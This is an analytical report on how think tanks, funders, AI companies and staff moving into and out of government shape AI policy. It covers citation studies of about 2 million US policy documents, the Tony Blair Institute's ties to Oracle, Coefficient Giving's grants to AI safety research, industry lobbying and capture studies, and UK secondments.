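Oduro and colleagues conclude that moving between research and policy depends on building relationships and learning to work in places where academics, officials and practitioners don't meet on equal terms. This is plausible and would help explain why cold emails get so few clicks from legislators. But three of the four researchers work at Data & Society, whose network is one of the two cases and exists to build such relationships. Two cases also can't show how often a good relationship changes a decision. Oduro and colleagues add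 that many academics may not know about the official channels already open to them. *Overton Engage* (2026) describes a database meant to address this by matching academics with openings.

As host, NIST decides what the consortium is for, and in May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and turned its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. Some earlier work continues, and a task group on chemical and biological security is restarting. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so an institute that had joined to work on safety had to accept a different mission or, presumably, leave. Members who stay may get close to the drafting of standards, because one task group writes "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that private bodies then finish.

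### Two million policy documents

Researchers can track published documents on a much larger scale than committee work. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million US policy documents from January 1998 to September 2021. The documents came from 231 think tanks and just over 100 government organisations, including Congress, federal agencies, states and cities. The study recorded the documents' citations to each other and nearly a million citations to scientific publications.

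Their source was Overton, a searchable index of policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) notes that Overton counts material from think tanks and non-governmental organisations, as well as governments, as policy documents. When an institute says that hundreds of "policy documents" have cited it, some of those may be reports by other institutes. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing citations from government separately.

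A document counts as science-based here if it cites at least one scientific publication. Government organisations cited other policy documents about 81,000 times, and in 60% of cases the cited document was not science-based. Most of the documents that were not science-based came from other parts of government. Think tanks were the most common source of science-based documents, followed by government and then intergovernmental organisations. They supplied close to 58% of the science-based documents cited in Congress and were the most common source in 13 of 17 policy areas.

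Think tanks are the main outside source of science-based policy documents for American government, at least among the sources that Kim and colleagues compared. The comparison left out universities, companies, and cases where officials cited a journal article directly. A document needed only one scientific reference to count as science-based, so even a long partisan report with a single footnote to a journal would qualify. When the researchers sorted the documents by scientific field instead of policy area, think tanks led in only 8 of 22 fields.

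**Committees and the majority party.** Kim and colleagues then compared congressional committee documents from periods of Democratic and Republican control, adjusting for policy area and trends over time. In the House, the odds that a document cited a left-leaning institute were about 50% higher under a Democratic majority, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning institute were nearly 40% higher under a Democratic majority, with no clear difference for right-leaning ones. The estimates draw on thousands of documents but only a few periods of party control, because the House changed hands only three times in those years.

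This complicates the use of citations to measure influence, because an institute can gain or lose citations after an election even if its research stays the same. The result fits Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's view that reports mostly give arguments to people who already agree with them.

**Institutes cite their own side more often.** Kim and colleagues classed 72 of the institutes as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological. Left-leaning institutes cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. For right-leaning institutes, the equivalent ratio was a little more than two. There are more left-leaning institutes to cite, but that would account for a ratio of only about 1.5 on the left.

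The left also grew steadily more insular over the two decades. The right showed no clear trend towards citing itself more, and its citations of left-leaning work rose but remained rare. The researchers checked whether new organisations entering the database explained the change, but the trend was almost identical without them. They suggest that the spread of new advocacy and single-issue groups on the left has tightened its internal networks.

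Kim and colleagues found that think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents were cited more by other think tanks, after allowing for ideology, age, income, location and number of publications. An institute whose share was 10 percentage points higher would get about 8% more citations. With the same adjustments, these institutes also scored higher on a measure of centrality that gives more weight to citations from heavily cited institutes. That result is less certain, because the estimate falls by more than half when the researchers leave out eight unusually influential institutes.

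Citations between documents that both used science were also less likely to stay within one political camp, especially when the science was highly cited. Both camps cited non-ideological institutes such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research more, but didn't cite each other much more. The researchers stress that they found an association, which might arise because less divisive topics attract more science. Centrality here also means standing among think tanks, which an institute could have even if no official acted on its work.

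The data end fourteen months before ChatGPT's release and cover all policy areas together, with no separate result for AI. Kim and colleagues recorded who cites whom but not how the source was used, so a committee that cites a report to reject it counts the same as one that adopts its main idea. A committee can also settle on a position first and then have its staff find reports to support it. The researchers say that influence can run through staff moves, lobbying, the media, private briefings and social ties, which citations don't capture.

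### Five ways to look for influence, and how each goes wrong

| Method | What it can detect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | An official document names an institute's work | Counts sources added to justify a decision already made, and misses ideas used without credit |
| Text matching | An official document shares wording with an institute's draft | Can mistake a common source for copying, and misses ideas that officials put in their own words |
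| Meeting records | Who met whom, and when | Treats access as persuasion, and misses calls, messages and dinners |
| Interviews | Motives, and events that nobody wrote down | Relies on memory and on people with a stake in the answer |
| Experiments | Whether a message caused a response | Measures small responses, such as clicks, that may not carry over to large decisions |

Text matching can be persuasive, because two documents don't share whole paragraphs by accident. Researchers have used it to study groups like the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that writes model bills for state legislatures. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) explains that researchers usually collect the model bills, gather a large body of legislation and run software that looks for reused text. The paper proposes that AI agents could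 also search by meaning. That should catch more paraphrases, but it would probably also produce more false matches between documents whose writers had similar ideas.

Even near-verbatim copying doesn't show what officials would have done without the text they copied. For example, 97% of the school guidance documents that Memon and colleagues read dealt with data privacy, but states would have covered privacy without TeachAI's model text because the law already deals with it in schools. TeachAI's influence is more likely to lie in the wording and in topics that no law required.

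Officials' own accounts and citation counts can give conflicting evidence of influence. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Love's count suggests that even the comments agencies cite usually don't change the rule. Both could be true, since an official may learn from a comment without changing the text. Former officials also have a reason to describe themselves as open to evidence. Think tank staff are tempted to overstate their influence because their funders want to hear that the work made a difference.

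Meeting records are useful mainly for timing. If a minister announced a policy before first meeting the institute that claims credit for it, the claim needs other evidence. If the meeting came first, the record shows only that the institute had a chance to persuade the minister.

Of the five methods, only experiments test cause and effect directly, because they randomly assign who gets the message. The email experiment with state legislators could show that a story or a fact sheet raised engagement. But nobody can randomly assign think tanks to national governments, so experiments can't measure their influence on the most important decisions.

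### An invented example: 50 proposals and a national plan

Suppose an institute publishes 50 proposals for its country's national AI strategy, and the government then releases a strategy that includes 20 of them. The institute tells its funders that the government adopted 40% of its ideas.

A researcher checks other submissions, reports and speeches from the same months and finds that other organisations had also proposed 16 of the 20, such as more computing power for universities and better AI training for civil servants. Without the institute, the government would still have heard these ideas, often from several sources, and would probably have included most of them. Nobody else is known to have made the other 4 proposals, which are 8% of the original 50. Those 4 are the best place to start looking for the institute's influence, because their presence in the plan is hardest to explain without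 the institute.

The rejected proposals are worth sorting too. Suppose they break down like this:

| | Others proposed it too | Only the institute proposed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the strategy | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not in the strategy | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 50 |

The government took up 62% of the institute's proposals that others had also made (16 of 26) and 17% of those that only the institute had made (4 of 24). It seems to have favoured ideas that were already popular, and the institute succeeded mostly when it proposed them.

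Even the 4 matches do not prove influence on their own. Civil servants may have been working on those ideas for a year already, and the institute may have heard about it and published first. An official who wanted outside support for an idea could have suggested it to the institute. A company could have made the same proposal in a private meeting that the researcher doesn't know about. Matches can also happen by chance. If officials working alone would have come up with one in six of the institute's 24 distinctive ideas, the expected number of matches is 4 even if the institute had no influence.

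The institute may still have influenced the 16 shared proposals. It may have published some of them years earlier, and the other organisations may have picked them up from there. In Kingdon's terms that would be successful softening up, and a count of unique proposals would miss it. The number of proposals the institute influenced could therefore be higher or lower than 4.

To get further, the researcher has to follow each proposal separately, a method political scientists call process tracing. Suppose one of the 4 is a public register of government algorithms that departments must update every 45 days. Three drafts of the strategy have no register, the institute briefs the responsible team in March, and the April draft has a register with the same unusual deadline. If a civil servant then confirms, with an email from the time, that the team took it from the briefing, that would be good evidence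 of influence for this one proposal. If the register was already in the January draft, the institute probably had nothing to do with it, even if the wording matches closely.

Anyone who compares an institute's papers with the 2025 US or UK AI plans faces the same problem, usually without the drafts. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies regulation, makes a related point about companies, which Tran and colleagues repeat. He argues that a rule matching what an industry wanted doesn't by itself show that the industry captured the regulator. The same standard should apply to critics of think tanks, since the matches an institute shows its funders are often the ones its opponents cite as proof of undue influence.

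## Who pays for AI policy advice, and what the money changes

Officials rarely pay for the think tank reports they read. A foundation, a company, another part of government or a wealthy individual usually pays, and the payer often has a view on AI policy or something to sell. This money can alter the advice that reaches officials without anyone changing a word of a report. Critics of an institute tend to assume that its funder decides what it says, and they can have a point even if the institute's usual reply, that no funder has ever told it what to write, is true.

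### Selection, steering and amplification

A funder can pick institutes that already agree with it (selection). An institute can change its topics or conclusions to win or keep a grant (steering). Money also lets an institute hire more people, publish more and meet more officials (amplification).

Funders can shift a debate without influencing what any institute says, by choosing institutes that already agree with them and paying for more of their work. Suppose ten institutes each publish one report a year on AI regulation, and three of them oppose new rules. A company gives those three enough money to publish three reports each. Officials now receive 16 reports, and 9 of them oppose new rules, so the minority view appears in most of the reports although no institute has changed its position. If the company had instead persuaded three of the other seven institutes to switch sides, 6 of 10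 reports would oppose new rules. The two shares, 56% and 60%, are so close that an official who sees only the reports can't tell which of the two happened.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer who thought companies commonly support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and don't need to pay anyone to change their view.

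| Effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The institute held the same position before the grant, and the funder turned down institutes that disagreed | The funder also pays institutes that oppose its interests |
| Steering | Topics, drafts or conclusions change after the grant, and change more than at similar institutes without one | The institute publishes findings that are awkward for the funder |
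| Amplification | Staff, publications and meetings with officials grow while positions stay the same | Officials hear the view just as often from institutes without the money |

Steering by donors is hard to detect because it often keeps a report from being written at all. A researcher who knows that the main donor sells cloud services may drop an idea for a paper on the cost of cloud contracts before mentioning it to a manager. Staff testimony and dated drafts can reveal some of this steering, but published reports mostly can't.

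### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) is the case with the most testimony from insiders. Its funders include Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services to governments and companies. His personal foundation has donated or pledged at least £257m to TBI since 2021, according to Geoghegan and Bulman's *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (2025).

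TBI is a clear case of amplification. It has more than 900 staff and works in at least 45 countries. Its turnover in 2023 was $145.3m, or roughly £117m. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of the best-known institutes in London, each had an income of about £4.3m in 2023–24, so TBI is about 27 times the size of either. Much of its work is advising governments abroad, so its advantage in British debates must be smaller, though probably still large. Ellison's £257m is more than twice TBI's 2023 turnover, but it covers several years and includes pledges, so his share of any one year's income can't be calculated from it.

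Ellison also has a commercial interest in what TBI recommends. Oracle has earned £1.1bn from the British public sector since the start of 2022, and TBI advises governments on how to store and join up their data.

Reporters interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained government documents through freedom of information requests. According to the staff, TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats by 2023. One TBI employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership, and Oracle staff scheduled meetings with TBI employees to "scope out opportunities". Awo Ablo came to sit on both organisations' boards. A former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy, and others said their work, including work for African governments, had started to feel like selling.

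The claims about risk matter most for AI safety. Two employees recalled that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft report. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, who worked on TBI's African programmes in 2022 and 2023, said on the record that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable power supplies and cybersecurity.

TBI denies that Oracle has bought anything. It says that it and Oracle are separate, that they work together to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests" or those of any other supplier. It also says that governments alone choose their technology and that it stays out of procurement. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, has said that there is no conflict of interest and that donations are ringfenced. Geoghegan and Bulman say there is no suggestion of illegality. Oracle and the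 foundation did not respond to them.

Ellison may have funded Blair because Blair already agreed with him, which could explain much of the overlap in their views on AI. The two have known each other since at least 2003, and people close to Blair describe his belief in AI as entirely sincere.

But selection doesn't easily explain a change after the money arrived, and there is some evidence of one. TBI's financial documents show that it offered "tech-related support" in one in five of the countries it worked with in 2020 and in more than four in five in 2022. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because many governments wanted help with vaccine logistics and digital records during the pandemic. Money can also change a think tank's reports without any instructions from the donor, by changing who works there. Former staff say the new money paid for senior recruits from the consulting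 firm McKinsey, who clashed with colleagues from humanitarian work.

Some of the most quotable evidence that Ellison's money shaped TBI's advice is weak. In February 2025 he told Blair, on a stage in Dubai, that Britain's health data was too "fragmented", and two weeks later TBI published a report calling the country's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose". Few institutes can write a report in two weeks, and TBI had already asked for a single point of access to health data in May 2024, so the remark can't have been the source of the idea. Ellison could still have influenced it, because he had been funding TBI since 2021. A TBI paper from August 2024 is more relevant, because it found "good reasons" to build new health records on a system that Oracle runs and described using a platform from Palantir, a rival, as "a controversial option".

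The 29 interviewees were not a random sample. Some had left because of Ellison's influence, which makes them more likely to want to talk to a reporter. *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, tells the same story from the same interviews, so the two articles count as one source. Better evidence would include the drafts containing the risk sections that were later removed, with the editors' names and comments, since editors also cut for length. Someone could also count how often recommendations in TBI's papers from before and after 2021 would have cost Oracle money.

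### Philanthropy for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the best-known philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it committed $55m over five years to Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and national security. In 2023 it gave more than $15m for work on AI and biosecurity to RAND, a large research organisation funded mostly by US government contracts, according to Politico.

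These grants raise the same questions as Ellison's. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so he too has had a financial interest in AI policy. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board until December 2023, when he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. RAND confirmed a Politico report that its staff had helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

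Selection is open in this case, because a foundation that wants to reduce catastrophic risk naturally looks for researchers who take that risk seriously. The grant created CSET, so at first there were no existing researchers to influence. That makes CSET a very clear example of amplification, and critics who ask whether the money changed its views should instead ask what officials would have heard about AI and security without the grant.

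RAND's case is a better test of whether funders steer research, because RAND existed for decades before the grants. Its publications carry a notice that they don't necessarily reflect sponsors' opinions, but this is weak evidence of independence because nearly every institute prints something similar. An experiment by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which RAND published in January 2024, is more persuasive. Teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and the models of that time made no measurable difference to how workable the plans were. A funder worried about AI and biological weapons would hardly have asked for that finding. But it is only one study, and it doesn't show how RAND chose its other studies.

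Critics in industry and on the political right say that safety groups are less independent than they look. Crozier (2026) makes that charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*. OpenAI has pursued it in court, where the company subpoenaed Encode, a small AI governance non-profit, and other groups that opposed its move towards a for-profit structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI's lawyer said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI couldn't believe they were "an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this".

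The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 gave little support to a common version of the industry argument, that safety rules would protect the largest companies from competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to limit competition, and in one of them an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer was more suspicious, and said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up.

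*AI Claims Political Neutrality*, in the conservative, Heritage Foundation-founded outlet *The Daily Signal*, reports that one think tank received two grants totalling $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, and points to Moskovitz's $38m donation to a group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. The think tank's membership in the State Policy Network, an alliance of conservative and libertarian institutes, complicates the article's case. If Coefficient Giving is choosing grantees that agree with it, they must agree about something other than party politics, and AI risk is the obvious candidate.

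Researchers who study AI's current harms have a different complaint. In a 2023 paper, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues argued that the field sustains itself through its own forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions. If they are right, outsiders may mistake agreement among many safety groups for independent confirmation, even though the groups share funders and friends. The objection concerns how views are amplified, so it can be fair even if every grantee believes what it publishes.

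Groups concerned with AI's present harms report a shortage of money. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* found that civil society organisations wanted to change public narratives about AI but lacked the funds and skills to do it. The finding doesn't show that safety philanthropy caused the shortage. Many of those groups would have trouble winning grants from a foundation devoted to catastrophic risk, however much it spent, and they also compete for attention with companies that have far more money than any foundation.

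### What AI companies and investors pay for

AI companies' announced grants for policy research grew from modest in 2025 to very large in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* described a 2025 plan for 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, or $2.5m at most. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with a $200m fund. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites proposals from universities, independent research institutes and policy research organisations, mostly for projects of $5m to $30m, with a minimum of $1m. It names no recipients.

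At the low end of that range, one project would bring in about as much as Policy Exchange or the Institute for Public Policy Research earns in a year. Anthropic says it learned that it couldn't manage many small grants at once. That is understandable, but large grants still favour institutes that are already big enough to run a $5m project.

The topics eligible for funding come largely from Anthropic's policy framework, published a month earlier: AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, worker ownership and public investment. Anthropic says it will also consider ambitious proposals on other topics. Several eligible topics run against its commercial interest, including taxes on computing power and on the use of AI models. This is some evidence that Anthropic isn't steering the research in its own favor, though it is easier to announce a topic than to publish unwelcome findings about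 it.

OpenAI spends much less on this kind of work. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1m for 14 projects, plus up to $1m in credits for its models. More than 400 people and organisations applied. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, working with the liberal Urban Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation and two Brussels institutes, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the European Centre for International Political Economy. Chalfant (2026) notes in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum.

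OpenAI's grants average about $71,000 in cash, and an institute as large as the American Enterprise Institute is unlikely to change its opinions for that. OpenAI says it wants grantees to challenge its ideas as well as build on them. The grants certainly give it a say over which questions are studied. The call for proposals followed a policy paper that OpenAI published in April, and the projects deal with work, tax, energy for data centres, public services and resilience. Three concern catastrophic or security risks, including one at the Institute for Security and Technology that will look for signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control. None of the 14 project summaries mentions licensing AI developers or making them liable for harm.

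This competition could provide an unusually good test of what funding does. If OpenAI released the applications, a researcher could compare the winners with those who nearly won, looking at the positions they held before the award and what they published after it. If the two groups already differed before the award, that would point to selection, while a difference that appeared only afterwards would point to steering or amplification. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

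Grants to institutes are still a small part of what the industry spends on politics. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130m. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180m from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The groups include super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for election spending. A news report on Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu's website says one industry-backed group had raised $125m by the end of 2025. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

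Some of the political money supports safeguards. Public First Action, which campaigns for them, has received two gifts of $20m from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) says that neither can go towards electing a candidate, and that it made the first because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The $40m total is forty times the cash that OpenAI has given to all 14 of its projects.

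A company can also pay for a coalition and benefit from its members' credibility. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI pledged $10m to advance a child safety bill in California and was the sole funder of the coalition behind it. The coalition's outreach to child safety groups did not mention this. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, people involved were shocked to find out, and one non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling". The groups may well have supported the bill anyway, in which case OpenAI did not influence their position. But neither they nor the legislators who saw a list of child safety organisations could take the funding into account, because nobody had told them about it.

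Much more money may come from the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in OpenAI worth roughly $130bn and is now one of the richest non-profits in the world. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that other non-profits fear the foundation could set a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy. An institute that hopes for a grant from the foundation has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI long before it applies.

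### Two studies of industry influence

Regulatory capture means that policy serves an industry at the expense of the public. Wei and colleagues use the term only when industry influence has produced a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, so persuading a government to adopt a sensible policy doesn't count.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy. They asked what companies wanted, showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, for instance when companies present regulation as a threat to America's position against China or offer their own voluntary commitments as the model for the law. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews; influence through academia in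 10; and companies' control over information about their own systems in 9. Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none.

Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Interviewees had the list in front of them, and people recognise more items on a list than they would think of unprompted. The sample was not random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Such people might have described the same meetings as ordinary consultation. The interviews also don't show how often the influence succeeded. Most interviewees didn't think US policy had been captured. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on which outcomes went against the public interest.

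Eight of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks. The possibility that industry money influences think tanks much as it does universities came up in three interviews, only one of which was with a think tank employee. People may notice the influence of money more easily at institutions other than their own.

The study's own funding deserves the same attention. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which paid for the work with gifts from "RAND supporters" whom the paper does not name. Wei and colleagues say that the study covers only corporate influence and that other interests can also influence policy, citing the paper by Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community. A RAND centre that studies catastrophic risk has therefore examined the influence of AI companies but not that of donors like RAND's own. That was a reasonable way to limit a small study, but somebody without such donors should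 examine their influence.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, political contributions, sponsorship of research, and disregard for existing laws. The researchers drew up the list from earlier research and weekly discussions among seven experts over ten months, then read 100 news articles to see how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances, most commonly of discourse and epistemic influence (attempts to control public debate or the production of knowledge) and evasion of the law. The most frequent justification, found in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

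The results depend heavily on where the articles came from. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from articles that the experts had collected because the topic was capture or regulation. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%.

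Neither pair of percentages measures how much lobbying goes on. Companies spent record sums on AI lobbying in 2025, but wire services usually report private meetings only if they leak. Lawsuits and fines make news, which may be why evasion of the law ranks so high. A company's grant to a think tank is even less likely than a meeting to become a Reuters story, so this method would miss most of the influence involving policy institutes.

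Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped the cases they couldn't agree on. Another team using the same definitions might well get a total other than 249.

The definitions are also broad. One mechanism, "Government adopting industry framing", would cover a minister who came to believe that AI is good for growth without any company's influence. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their list of mechanisms is a useful checklist for investigators, but their evidence doesn't support much more than that. Their laboratory's funders include the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and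 the European AI & Society Fund, whose own research treats narratives as a source of power for large technology companies. Selection seems as likely here as at a safety institute.

### Does independence improve advice? Eleven institutes in Pakistan

Capture studies look at who influences policy, while Abdul Ghaffar, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Advising under constraint*, ask whether an institute's independence affects its advice. They studied Pakistan, where foreign donors are prominent and many institutes are part of the state, the military or a university. They covered national policy in general and did not examine AI separately.

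Researchers started with 33 think tanks and kept the 11 that had data on staff and budgets and published downloadable policy papers. They extracted 335 pieces of advice from 50 of these think tanks' documents, mostly from 2020. They classified advice as substantive if it would change a policy's content, its funding or an institution's mandate, and as procedural otherwise. After controlling for the other characteristics they measured, they found more autonomous institutes gave more substantive advice. Institutes that collaborated more gave more specific advice.

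Abdul Ghaffar and colleagues coded autonomy by legal and administrative status, so their result doesn't show that independence from funders improves advice. An institute funded entirely by one billionaire counts as fully independent if it isn't part of the state, the military, a university or a party. TBI would presumably count as fully independent too.

The result may be unreliable because autonomy is a characteristic of the institute, and the 335 pieces of advice came from only 11 institutes. If two or three of the independent ones happened to write unusually concrete papers, they could have produced most of the effect. The paper also describes autonomy as either independent or not, but its summary statistics run from 1 to 3. The selection rule left out institutes that advise informally, and much of the influence in Pakistan may come from informal advice.

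The research that Abdul Ghaffar and colleagues review is more directly about money. Taylor and Oviedo found that in Africa, short project grants tie institutes to the donor's agenda, while flexible support for running costs lets them choose their own subjects. Djordjevic and Stone found that foreign funding in the Western Balkans had helped think tanks avoid becoming instruments of their governments. A donor's money can therefore make an institute more independent of the state but more dependent on the donor. OpenAI's six-month grants are clearly the restrictive kind, although they are too small to matter much to the larger recipients.

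### What disclosure rules and transparency ratings show

Disclosure rules depend on an organisation's legal form, so the funding for similar work can be public in one case and secret in another. In the United States, private foundations have to list their grants in public tax filings, but ordinary charities don't have to name their donors publicly, and neither do groups like Public First Action, which can campaign on policy. The public knows about Anthropic's $40m because Anthropic announced it.

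Build American AI, a campaign group connected to the industry-backed Leading the Future, is also exempt from disclosing its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, as saying that he had four funders for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI has described Brockman's donation to Leading the Future as personal. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that the company, unlike many technology companies, has neither started nor funded a political action committee. Because of the exemption, outsiders cannot reconcile these statements from public filings.

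Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to limit industry influence. One cited the US laws on registering lobbyists and foreign agents as examples that work, because the government enforces them strictly. Another described dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition", which suggests that rules are easily stretched when guests interpret them for themselves.

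Ratings of think tanks rely on what institutes choose to publish. Transparify, an international project, has awarded up to five stars for how fully an institute lists its donors and the amounts they give. Who Funds You? grades British institutes from A to E on similar criteria. Because both reward openness, readers can easily mistake a high grade for a sign of independence. An institute with a single donor would score well if it published the exact sum, while one with fifty small, unnamed donors would score badly, even though none of them gives enough to threaten it.

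TBI's turnover, its top salary and Ellison's £257m are all public, but these figures don't show whether anyone took the risks out of a report, as staff claimed. Freedom of information law helped reveal TBI's dealings with the government because it applies to public bodies, but it gives nobody the right to see TBI's own drafts or its correspondence with Oracle. An institute that wanted to settle the question could publish its grant agreements. Readers would learn more from knowing whether a funder can choose the topics, read drafts before publication or withdraw the money early than from a more precise funding figure.

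## How people move between think tanks, government and AI companies

A funder that pays for someone to work inside a ministry gives officials a person to ask when they have a question, whereas a report may go unread. People also move the other way, from government into institutes and AI companies, and a few have worked in all three. Critics call this movement the revolving door.

### What a person takes to the next job

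Employers usually justify these hires by citing the person's technical knowledge. Someone who has tested language models can tell a minister's office in an afternoon whether a supplier's promise is plausible. People also bring their contacts, and former colleagues tend to return their calls. They seldom take draft files with them, but someone who has spent a year on a policy paper can rewrite most of it from memory.

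People outside government find it harder to judge which policy options are realistic. A former official knows which proposals the finance ministry has already rejected, which lawyers will object and when the next budget closes. A think tank that hires one can stop writing papers that have no chance of influencing policy.

Rules on jobs after government deal with only some of this. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which cover British civil servants, aim to stop officials from favouring a firm that might hire them later, leavers from exploiting contacts or sensitive information, and firms from gaining an improper advantage from what a new employee saw in office. But Cabinet Office guidance on the rules lets leavers draw on their "skills and experience". They are therefore free to take a company their judgement about what government will accept, which it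 may value more than any single secret.

Placing people in government also changes how officials receive their advice. The lobbying experiments suggested that legislators trust their own staff more than lobbyists, and someone on loan from an institute brings outside views but has some of the standing of staff. Departments find this combination useful, and critics object to it.

### Four routes

| Route | Who pays | How it usually ends |
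|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The outside employer, which the host often reimburses | The person goes back to the outside employer |
| Fellowship | A foundation, charity, company or public body | The placement expires, and the fellow often looks for a permanent job in policy |
| Political or ministerial appointment | The government, or nobody if the role is unpaid | The task ends, or the minister or administration leaves |
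| Later job in industry | The company | No fixed end |

People on secondment to the UK civil service work for a department but remain employees of their home organisation, according to Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments*. The host usually refunds the salary, but Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme*, which arranges exchanges between central and local government, allows the home employer to keep paying all of it. This hardly matters when the home employer is a city council, but if a think tank with views on the policy in question paid the salary, the department would be accepting free labour from an interested party.

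### Staff on loan to the UK technology department

The best-documented cases come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy until the government abolished it in 2026. According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, TBI and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior staff to work at DSIT. The Ellison Institute is a research organisation in Oxford founded by Larry Ellison, whose foundation also funds TBI.

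In November 2024 TBI seconded Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to DSIT at its own expense. He stayed for 11 months. According to his LinkedIn profile, he advised the government on delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which came out two months after he arrived. TBI says the secondment was public knowledge because he announced it at the time.

Westgarth arrived at DSIT too late to work on the review behind the plan from inside the department while Matt Clifford was leading it. Clifford's term as lead reviewer ended on 3 September 2024, according to a list of appointments in Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Westgarth did arrive in time for the government's response and for decisions about what to do first. Those decisions may matter more, since a plan with dozens of recommendations leaves officials plenty of room to choose. No published document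 shows that his presence changed a decision.

Laura Gilbert ran the data science team in 10 Downing Street from September 2020 to January 2025 and set up the Incubator for AI, a government unit that builds AI tools for public services. openDemocracy reports that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) hired her and then seconded her straight back to her old job, and it calls this arrangement a potential loophole in the rules on lobbying former colleagues.

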